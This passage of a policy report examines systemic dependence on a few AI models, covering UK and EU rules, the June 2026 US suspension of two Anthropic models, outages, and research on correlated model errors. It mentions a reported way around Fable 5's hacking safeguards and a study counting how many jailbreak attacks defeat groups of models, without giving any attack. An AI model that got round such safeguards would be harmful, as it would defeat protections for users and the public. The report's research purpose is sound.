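Britain plans to extend the idea through the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to organisations already covered by cybersecurity rules, including energy and water companies, transport operators and hospitals. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulated organisations would have to submit an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within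 72 (Shelby, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2026).

The bill as introduced let a regulator designate only companies that directly supply a regulated organisation. The dictation company that sells to a thousand hospitals could be designated, but the maker of the model inside its product could not, unless it also sold directly to hospitals. The clause the government proposed in autumn 2026 might close this gap for some model makers. Even then, the bill is about the security and operation of computer systems, so a model that ran normally but garbled drug names would not fit it well.

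The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will probably become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines likely in 2028, according to Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK’s critical suppliers*. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* adds that many of the details will come in later regulations.

### Competition policy

Supplier rules leave many firms dependent on the same few companies, whereas competition policy tries to give those firms more choice. According to the FSB, this is difficult because developing a model is expensive and because large technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together, sometimes with conditions or prices that discourage customers from using anyone else's. Buying them together may be cheaper and work better, but it makes switching suppliers more expensive.

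A competition authority could restrict such bundles, or block a merger between a cloud company and a model developer. Legislators can also make switching easier. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and bans switching fees from 12 January 2027. For AI products, though, the fee may be the smaller part of the cost of switching. Whatever the law required of providers, the Frankfurt bank would still have to re-test its fraud tool with the new model.

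More competition would also make the largest joint failures in the second section's arithmetic rare but the smaller ones more common. This usually benefits the financial system as a whole, but not if the new companies all fine-tune the same open-weight model. The FSB adds that a bank with too many suppliers may find its systems too complex to manage.

The FSB suggests that competition authorities share what they know about AI markets with financial supervisors. This could help the supervisors, because when the FSB surveyed authorities in 2025, it found little evidence that they were assessing in any depth how easily banks could replace their AI services.

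### Publicly supported alternatives

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The act is meant to increase the number of data centres in the EU and reduce dependence on a few foreign cloud companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). European providers held about 29% of the EU's cloud market in 2017, and their share has fallen since.

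WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to support cloud and AI technology developed in the EU. The proposal also sets out four levels of protection from foreign control, which public bodies would use to judge cloud services before buying them. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) adds that public buyers would have to follow an "open source first" principle.

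Such a law became easier to argue for nine days later, when the US government ordered an American AI company to cut off foreign nationals from its best models. DigiconAsia linked the order to the law. Registers and exit plans cannot stop a foreign government from giving such an order, and a bank's second supplier is of little use if the order covers both. Europeans could keep using a model that they run in their own data centres. Preferring open-source models would help in the same way, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry has already downloaded.

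The proposal would do much less about shared mistakes. If Europe's governments all adopted one publicly supported model, they would replace an American single point of failure with a European one. The model's errors would appear in every ministry that used it, and it might well be less capable than the models it replaced. New data centres alone would not end the dependence on foreign developers, because a European cloud company can run American models in them.

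Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and they may start by defining its terms. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted at least 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the 129-page text and found no definition.

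## Evidence on whether a model's failures reach all its users at once

Supplier rules and duties on model makers both assume that firms sharing a model fail together. When a provider switches off a model that customers reach over the internet, they all lose it at once, as happened in June 2026 with two of the most capable models on the market. The evidence on shared mistakes is less clear. Different models often err on the same cases, but researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from anything the models have in common.

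### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models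 instead of chips.

The government was worried that people could get around the safeguards meant to stop them using Fable 5 for hacking, and researchers at Amazon had reported one way to do so. Anthropic called the finding narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and complained that the letter gave no details. It later tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including some from its competitors, could find the same software flaws. If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 removed very little of the ability that worried the government. But S&P Global quotes Kessler, the head of export controls, as saying that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

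The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler noted that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

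Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to such access. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

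Other customers had to find out where they were using the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and workflow that called either model, and to check aliases and automatic fallbacks. Some companies could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software switched to the newest model automatically. The law firm suggested rerouting work to another model, but warned that contracts, data rules or regulators might require a review first.

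On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including American organisations that run critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, a minor new fault that affects every Fable 5 user.

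Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days. Every product that called it lost the model on the same night, whatever its industry and whether or not it had foreign users, so the failures were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1 in the variance formula given earlier). Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too, and were due to get it back slightly later than Anthropic's own customers.

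The damage was probably limited, mainly because the models had been on sale for only three days, which is too little time for a bank or hospital to build and test a critical service on one. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a dictation tool that ran on Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected. If the order had covered a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year, many of them would have had about three hours to find a replacement, like the Frankfurt bank in the previous section. If it had covered all of Anthropic's models, firms could not have switched to an older one.

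### Ordinary outages

Technical outages are more frequent than government orders, but usually shorter and less complete. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI had elevated error rates for more than ten hours, both in ChatGPT and in the API that other companies' products call. Many requests still went through, so a product that retried failed requests could often keep working, though slowly. Failures of this kind are strongly correlated, but ρ is below 1.

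A second outage shows that switching to a different model may not be enough. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare reported that the problem began at 11:20 UTC, that most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and that all systems were back to normal at 17:06. People had difficulty reaching services including ChatGPT and Claude. These run on different models from competing companies, but an office that kept one as a backup for the other could still have lost both for part of a working day. Cloudflare was a shared conduit like the one NASA describes, and no duty on the maker of either model would have prevented the outage.

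### How the question about shared mistakes arose

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 1 to an employer. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter mistakenly ranks the best candidate last 20% of the time, independently of the other recruiter. An algorithm makes the same mistake 10% of the time.

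If both firms rely on their recruiters, the best candidate stays unemployed only when both recruiters misjudge her, which happens 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, she stays unemployed 10% of the time, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
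| This firm uses its recruiter | 5.82 | 5.51 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.31 | 5.55 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 5.55 each instead of 5.82. They lose out even though the algorithm works properly and is as accurate as its maker promised.

*Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues mentioned earlier, tests whether real systems behave like this by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, all three would wrongly reject the same person 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually do so 2% of the time, the ratio is 20.

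The experiments reliably found a higher ratio when systems shared training data. When systems shared a foundation model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. These foundation-model experiments were the most direct test at the time of the argument that products inherit a model's defects. Their results support the cautious version of that argument in the body of the 2021 Stanford report better than the bold version in its summary.

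In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, all the available systems got the same cases wrong more often than chance would explain. When a company improved its system, most of the gains were on cases that a competitor's system already got right. Someone whose case every system got wrong could therefore see several rounds of improvements without benefiting.

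### Overlapping errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, tested whether large language models from different developers make the same mistakes. It covered more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exams. On one of the two exam collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten. Models from the same company agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

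*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, measures how similar two models are by how much they agree beyond the level expected from their accuracy alone. If each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results match on 68%. If their results instead match on 84%, they have closed half of the gap between 68% and complete agreement, which gives a score of 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models used to grade other models' work favoured those similar to themselves.

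If this trend has continued, then as models improve, a second supplier becomes less useful as a check on the first. The models make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors are common to both.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasting rather than exams. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked for the probability of each event. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and 0.78 after he removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concluded that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

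That conclusion is too strong, because the method produces high correlations even when the forecasts are unrelated. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, so they move together. If two people chose their forecasts independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes these from earlier work by others. Calculating the same figure for human forecasters on these 568 questions would be more informative.

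His other results are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community, whose forecasts were much more accurate, did not visibly adopt the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. That test used only 179 questions and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. The models are also several generations old.

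### Hard questions or shared faults

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of shared error depend on how the analyst accounts for this. Two of them had co-written earlier papers warning about shared errors, Nikhil Garg the one with Kim and Raghavan the one with Kleinberg.

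Suppose an exam has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Two models each get 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions overall, so multiplying their overall error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of questions. In fact, both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 12.25% of the hard ones, or 6.25% on average. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find a correlation of about 0.14 between the models' errors and might wrongly attribute it to shared training.

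Jo and colleagues borrowed a remedy from educational testing, item response theory:

Pr(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated these values from the models' answers, predicted how often each model should be right on each question, and then checked whether the models departed from those predictions on the same questions. Missing the same easy question therefore adds much more to two models' measured correlation than missing the same very hard one.

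They applied this to the two exam collections that Kim and colleagues had used. One has 14,042 questions answered by 72 models, and the other has 11,994 answered by 451. The models looked strongly correlated before any adjustment for difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

A second experiment suggests that this result may come from the method rather than from the models having few faults in common. Jo and colleagues judge how hard a question is by how many models get it wrong. The method is therefore least able to detect faults that all the models share, because it classifies the affected questions as hard and finds no correlation left to explain. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, those models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation among them emerged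 as the researchers added models from other companies. They saw the same pattern in 57 small programs that they had trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however closely the models agree, an analyst can construct a definition of "difficulty" under which the models are independent. Statistics alone therefore can't determine which common causes count as innocent, so someone has to decide.

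This weakens the claim that sharing a model, a training method or a dataset has caused the overlap, but the overlap is still there. If a hospital's two dictation tools garble the same drug name, the second can't be used to catch the first one's error, whether the name is hard for any machine to transcribe or both tools were trained on the same bad recordings. The cause does affect the remedy, because buying from a third supplier may help with a fault that two models share, but not with a recording that no model can transcribe.

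### What shared data can and cannot explain

Theoretical work helps separate the causes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely fail on the same person.

Training several models can sometimes prevent them all from making the same mistake. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, so two runs on the same data can produce models that make mistakes about different people. If a mistake comes from those random choices, the chance that every model makes it falls as more models are trained. For one class of training methods, that chance provably shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

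But if the mistake comes from a gap in the data, training again on the same data doesn't help. Suppose one speaker in 10,000 has a particular accent, and a company collects recordings from 10,000 people at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the accent, in which case every model trained on the recordings may misunderstand people who do. To reduce the chance of missing the accent to 1%, the company would need about 46,000 speakers, and for 0.1% about 69,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method can avoid this need for more data.

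This fits the 2022 finding that shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while a shared model did so only sometimes. It also suggests that competing models may share gaps, since their developers use much of the same public text. But the theorem concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has shown how large the effect is for today's general-purpose models.

### The case that monoculture does little harm

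People are not necessarily worse off when everyone's algorithm makes the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the most common objection to algorithmic monoculture, that a person rejected by one employer's algorithm will be rejected by all. The paper mainly discusses hiring and considers the extreme case in which algorithms make every decision.

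If 90 firms hire one person each and 100 people apply, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared algorithm, a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next, because the first firm's runner-up becomes the top candidate once its first choice is hired. Hedden and Raghavan check this with three candidates and two firms. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate misses out in two of them. Separate algorithms can produce 36 combinations of rankings, and the candidate misses out in 12. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the candidate's chance of missing out is one in three either way.

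A more worrying possibility is that a shared algorithm excludes a whole group, such as people of one ethnicity. It seems much more likely that one algorithm is biased against a group than that 90 separate ones all are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude a group, even if none of them ranks its members last. A candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Which arrangement is worse depends on how biased the algorithms are. If each one is extremely biased against some group, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones might not. If none is that biased, only separate algorithms can exclude a whole group. A shared algorithm also makes bias easier to find and correct, because its ranking explains who was hired.

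Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about the quality of decisions more seriously. Separate algorithms pool more information, and they are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. If a shared algorithm is only as good as each of the separate ones, the separate ones do better overall. But a developer could combine them all into one system, called an ensemble, for every firm to use. In the example with two recruiters, both firms could use a ranking that begins with each recruiter's first choice. The best candidate would then miss out only 4% of the time, the same as when the firms acted separately. An ensemble can always imitate the separate algorithms in this way, and it can often do better by weighing their outputs against each other. Hedden and Raghavan admit that it is unclear whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

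Their argument about exclusion is convincing for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They concede that if every firm hired anyone above a certain score, more people would find work under separate algorithms, but they set this case aside because it assumes that extra jobs exist. Lending is closer to this case than hiring is. If two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, 10% get no loan from either bank when the banks share a model, and 1% when their errors are independent. In medicine, patients don't compete for correct diagnoses, so a sepsis tool that misses one patient does not save another. If all hospitals share the tool's mistake, a patient missed at one has no second chance at another.

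The ensemble addresses a different concern from most of the rules in the earlier sections. It reduces mistakes, but everyone still depends on one system, which can break down or disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did. The algorithms it combines also need to differ from one another. Five products that all call the same model offer much less variety than five built on different models. Once every firm has bought the ensemble, few customers may be left to pay for developing the separate algorithms.

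### A measurement that would settle it

Most of the studies of language models tested them as their developers released them, using exam questions. Hospitals and banks use finished products with their own instructions, filters and human checks, any of which could remove a shared error or add a new one. A better test would run many such products on the same real cases and compare how often both products in a pair fail on the same case, for pairs that share a model and pairs that do not.

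Suppose a dozen dictation tools transcribe the same 10,000 medical recordings, and each makes a serious error on 5% of them. If the errors were independent, two tools would both err on 0.25% of the recordings. Suppose instead that two tools built on different models both err on 2%, and two built on the same model both err on 3%.

Difficult recordings or common training data must explain most of the overlap in this example, because tools with different models already fail together eight times as often as chance would predict. Sharing a model adds one percentage point to the joint error rate, so a hospital that changed its backup tool to one with a different model would avoid a third of the joint errors. If the rate had been 0.5% with different models and 4.5% with the same model, the change would avoid almost nine-tenths of them.

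This comparison avoids much of the difficulty that Jo and colleagues describe, because every pair faces the same recordings and nobody has to estimate how hard each one is. The result still depends on which other models the researchers include, which is useful to a hospital if they include the models it could buy. However, companies that choose the same model may also resemble each other in other ways, such as using the same recordings for fine-tuning. Researchers could address this by persuading some companies to swap the model inside their tool and checking whether the joint errors fall.

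The practical obstacle is finding out which model each tool runs on, since researchers may have only the supplier's word for it.

### Weaknesses in common

Products that use the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, but less is known about products that use different models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how far models share weaknesses by estimating how many different attacks it would take to defeat every model in a group. The number could range from one attack, if all the models had the same weakness, to one per model, if they had none in common.

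The study tested a group of six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a more varied group of eight from five developers. It then trained each group on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and after that on text written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, repeating the test after each round of training. The table gives the average number of attacks needed.

| | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's text | After further training on Claude Opus's text |
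|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The original models already shared some weaknesses, though the figures probably exaggerate the overlap. Some models complied with a harmful request without any attack, which lowers the number of attacks needed even if the models share no weaknesses. The more varied group needed more attacks per model, as expected.

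Learning from the same teacher made the students easier to defeat together, only partly because each became weaker. In a further group of ten small models, resistance to individual attacks fell by 5.3%, while the measure of shared resistance fell by 15%. The size of the effect varied a lot. DeepSeek-R1's text caused most of the decline in the larger group and Claude Opus's text in the smaller one, so the numbers are a poor guide to what would happen with other models. The experiments also used models whose weights the researchers had, not the leading commercial ones.

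Buyers can't easily tell whether one model was distilled from another. A bank that wants two independent models might choose one from an American company and one from a Chinese company, and find out only after an attack that both were distilled from the same model.

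## Whether duties on model makers reduce the danger of dependence

The shutdown of June 2026 cut off every user of two models overnight, and none of the AI Act's duties on model makers would have prevented it. Those duties do the most to limit dangerous abilities and a good deal to limit weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but they do little to prevent ordinary mistakes and almost nothing to keep models available. Supporters of the Act can fairly reply that the worst harms should come first, but that priority means the duties protect Europeans more from dangerous models than from dependence on a few models.

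### Which duty addresses which failure

The table covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the Code of Practice, and marks those that apply only to the upper tier.

| Failure | What could prevent it | What could shorten it | What could help users recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailability | Protection against cyberattacks (upper tier) | Nothing | Technical information about possible replacements |
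| Shared mistake | Information for builders about training data; testing, if the provider treats the mistake as a systemic risk (upper tier) | Incident reports to the AI Office (upper tier) | Nothing |
| Shared weakness | Adversarial testing and safeguards (upper tier) | Monitoring after release and incident reports (upper tier) | Nothing |
| Dangerous ability | Testing, safeguards and a decision not to release (upper tier) | Restricting or withdrawing the model, unless people have downloaded it | Nothing, and the victims may not be users |

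The duties work best against dangerous abilities, because a provider that finds one in testing can withhold the model or restrict access to it. This protects even a hospital that has never used the model, whether or not anyone depends on the model.

Shared weaknesses also get serious attention, because the Code requires robust safeguards, which the provider of a hosted model can improve for every customer at once. But this protection may lapse while customers still need it, since the standard for the upper tier rises as models improve. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for a more stable standard. They point out that an older model is as risky as before when a better one appears, and that its developer typically gives less attention to its safety from then on. A company that takes three years to replace the model in its dictation tool would still be relying on the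 older model during that period.

The duties are weaker against shared mistakes. A provider probably doesn't have to test whether its model garbles drug names, because transcription is hardly an ability specific to the most advanced models. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), providers in the lower tier don't have to monitor a model after release or report serious incidents, even if people die.

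The Act does not specifically require providers in either tier to tell their other customers about an incident. Suppose ten companies sell dictation tools built on one model, and one of them discovers a dangerous error. That company has no duty to tell the model's provider. If it does, an upper-tier provider may have to inform the AI Office, but the other nine companies may hear nothing. They could argue that the provider must now include the error in its description of the model's limitations, but only if they already knew about it.

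### Continuity, notice and moving to another model

Nothing in Article 53, Article 55, Annex XII or the Code's safety chapter requires a provider to keep a model running, warn customers before withdrawing it or help them move to another. The chapter's glossary mentions a model's retirement only as the point at which the provider can stop monitoring it.

Providers voluntarily give notice of model shutdowns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish schedules with shutdown dates and recommended replacements, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Google's schedule omits the date it gave notice, which makes it hard to check how much warning customers had.

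*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits of generally available models stay valid, found that the notice providers say they will give before shutting down a model ranges from none to six months. It could compare policy with practice in only two cases, and in both the provider gave less notice than promised. Mistral gave three months instead of six for one of its large models. OpenAI also gave three months, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that customers can't rely on the published period. Even six months is shorter than the gap between annual audits, so a model that a company had checked for bias could be gone before the next audit was due.

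Missing a deadline has worse consequences with a hosted model than with ordinary software. Developers who ignore a warning that a software library is out of date can usually keep using the old version, and earlier research found that Java developers largely did ignore such warnings. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request to a hosted model fails from the shutdown date. It also cites evidence that average test scores can hide new errors that appear after a company switches models.

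For example, an old model might get 500 of 10,000 medical recordings wrong and its replacement only 400. If the replacement corrects 350 of the old errors, 150 remain, so it gets 250 recordings wrong that the old model got right. Doctors who have learned to double-check the old model's usual mistakes may not know where to look for the new ones. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) makes the related point that the habits people build around one model may not carry over to another that does the same job.

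Article 25(4) gives makers of high-risk products some help by requiring them and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the makers need to comply with the Act. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for these agreements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) mentions existing templates, including sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. A dictation company could ask for six months' notice in such a contract, but the provider could refuse because the article concerns compliance, not continuity. A bank is in a stronger position because financial law requires its contracts for critical functions to include a transition period.

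### The study of reach

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how the number of people who use a model might help decide whether it poses a systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for instance by typing a prompt or calling it through an API. It excludes people who only read an AI-generated article or receive an automated decision, because otherwise every internet user would count.

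The researchers are mainly concerned with bias in a broad sense. A chatbot's slight political slant may have little effect on any one person but could shift public debate if millions use the chatbot. The same applies to gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or to misleading answers about climate change. A model doesn't have to be advanced to cause such harm. They consider these risks less severe than those from dangerous abilities, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

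Röttger and colleagues also asked whether moving a widely used model into the upper tier would help. The third draft of the Code, the latest at the time, singled out four risks, all of which came from advanced capabilities. The drafters had deliberately narrowed the list, and risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination appeared only as further possibilities. Röttger and colleagues still thought most of the duties were general enough to help, since a provider could report on bias in the same document as on weapons.

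Their finding also holds for the final Code. The Code lists reach as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk and user numbers as a possible source, but a link to the most advanced capabilities remains "essential". Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation is closest to the study's concern because it involves large populations, but it covers strategic attempts to distort beliefs, not unintended slant. The experts who led the drafting have urged the Commission to say clearly that the upper tier's duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

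Röttger and colleagues propose that every organisation that provides a model to thousands of users, including cloud companies that host other firms' models, report its number of users each month. A user would be anyone who made more than a set number of requests that month, through an app or an API. The researchers expect hundreds of organisations to qualify. The enforcement authority would add up the figures for each model. Reports would start several months before the authority set a threshold for reach, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed. The researchers rejected download counts, which don't measure use, and surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using. They did not examine whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

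This would improve on counting registered business users. Suppose 20 software companies call a model through an API and 200,000 doctors use their products. The model's provider may know of only 20 customers, but the software companies would also report the doctors. The total would still leave out the millions of patients whose notes the doctors dictate.

The model would also fall below the threshold, since the study suggests that reach should matter only when it affects millions of users. A chatbot that five million people use only to write birthday poems would pass. The study acknowledges that a model may also pose a systemic risk because of its use in health care, infrastructure or finance, but does not examine this. That is reasonable for a study of user numbers, but the proposal therefore does not measure the kind of dependence that matters most in an outage. To measure it, the authority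 would need to know which services would stop and how long they could manage without the model.

### Severe harms first

One reply is that the Act's priorities are right. An outage ends when the model comes back, and a provider can correct a mistake, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that a test based on reach could burden many more companies, draw attention away from what some consider the most serious risks, and require regulators to have expertise in social effects as well as security. The Code's lead drafters wrote its safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Extending it to every popular model could make its duties too heavy for the newly covered providers or too light for the most dangerous models.

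The second part of the reply is that other laws deal with continuity. Signatories to the Code recognise that other EU laws complement it. Banks already need exit plans, and the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires hospitals above a certain size to plan for disruption and manage risks from their suppliers.

This reply justifies what the Act makes providers test for, but it is less convincing as a defence of the Act's lack of a duty to give notice. Priorities matter when two tasks compete for the same people, but a provider could announce a shutdown six months ahead without taking anyone off its tests for weapons risks. The other laws also place their duties mainly on the customer. A hospital can prepare a backup, but it can't make a provider keep a model running while staff test the replacement.

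### Who is better placed to prevent harm

Before the Act gave model providers their own duties, companies that built products on models said they could not answer for a model's faults, and model developers said they could not answer for what others did with their models. Meyers and colleagues describe how legislators wanted to avoid this mutual blame. Both sides had a point, because nobody has complete information about a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system and what happens if it fails, but may not know about limitations that others found further up the supply chain.

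*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests four grounds for giving a duty to one company instead of another: whether it controls the cause of the harm, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product, and is able to act. If a model sometimes reveals personal data from its training, these grounds favour giving the duty to the provider, which controls the training and has the expertise to change it. If doctors trust a diagnostic tool too much, they favour the hospital, which can see the problem and train the doctors.

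Hacker and Holweg add an economic argument for acting at the source, which is that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer could test for a common fault for €1 million, while each company that built on the model would spend €20,000 to do the same. With 5,000 such companies, testing at the source would save €99 million. With 50, the two approaches would cost the same, so the case for the developer's duty grows with the number of companies that depend on the model.

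But testing at the source can't replace testing in use. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a factory gives a language model access to its maintenance manuals, one of which is out of date, and a worker gets hurt. The model repeats the manual correctly, so a test that compared its answers with the manual would show no error. Hacker and Holweg would leave such cases to liability law and the rules for high-risk products, which give the company that built the system a reason to check the manuals.

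They therefore want the provider to test the original model under general conditions, and the company that adapts it to test the result in its intended setting. If the provider keeps the original, investigators can later give both versions the same input. An error that appears only in the adapted version probably comes from the adaptation. A provider that deletes a retired model may destroy the evidence of who caused an earlier harm.

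Hacker and Holweg also object to using the one-third compute threshold alone to decide when a company that adapts a model becomes its provider, because research has shown that a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They would keep the threshold but add a structured check for likely harms. Under this check, a firm that fine-tuned a model on news reports of criminal accusations could become a provider well below the threshold, since its model might start accusing innocent people. The check would catch dangerous changes that the threshold misses, but small firms would find it harder to predict their legal position. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for these firms without reducing their liability.

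Whichever company has the duty, it needs information from the others. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that a company building on a model largely has to rely on the provider's documents for information about the model itself. Meyers and colleagues recommend that every company in the chain share what the others need to deal with an incident. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the recommendation would give both more work. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a firm that turns a general-purpose product into a high-risk one can already expect cooperation from the original provider under the Digital Omnibus. That helps the firm comply with the Act, but doesn't ensure that it hears about faults other customers have found.

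Teichmann's four grounds also favour requiring the provider to give notice before it retires a model, a duty he does not discuss. The provider normally chooses the retirement date and knows it before anyone else. It has profited from its customers' dependence, and it can usually keep an old model running for a few more months. On each ground, the duty to have a backup ready belongs to the customer.

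### Whether compliance costs leave fewer providers

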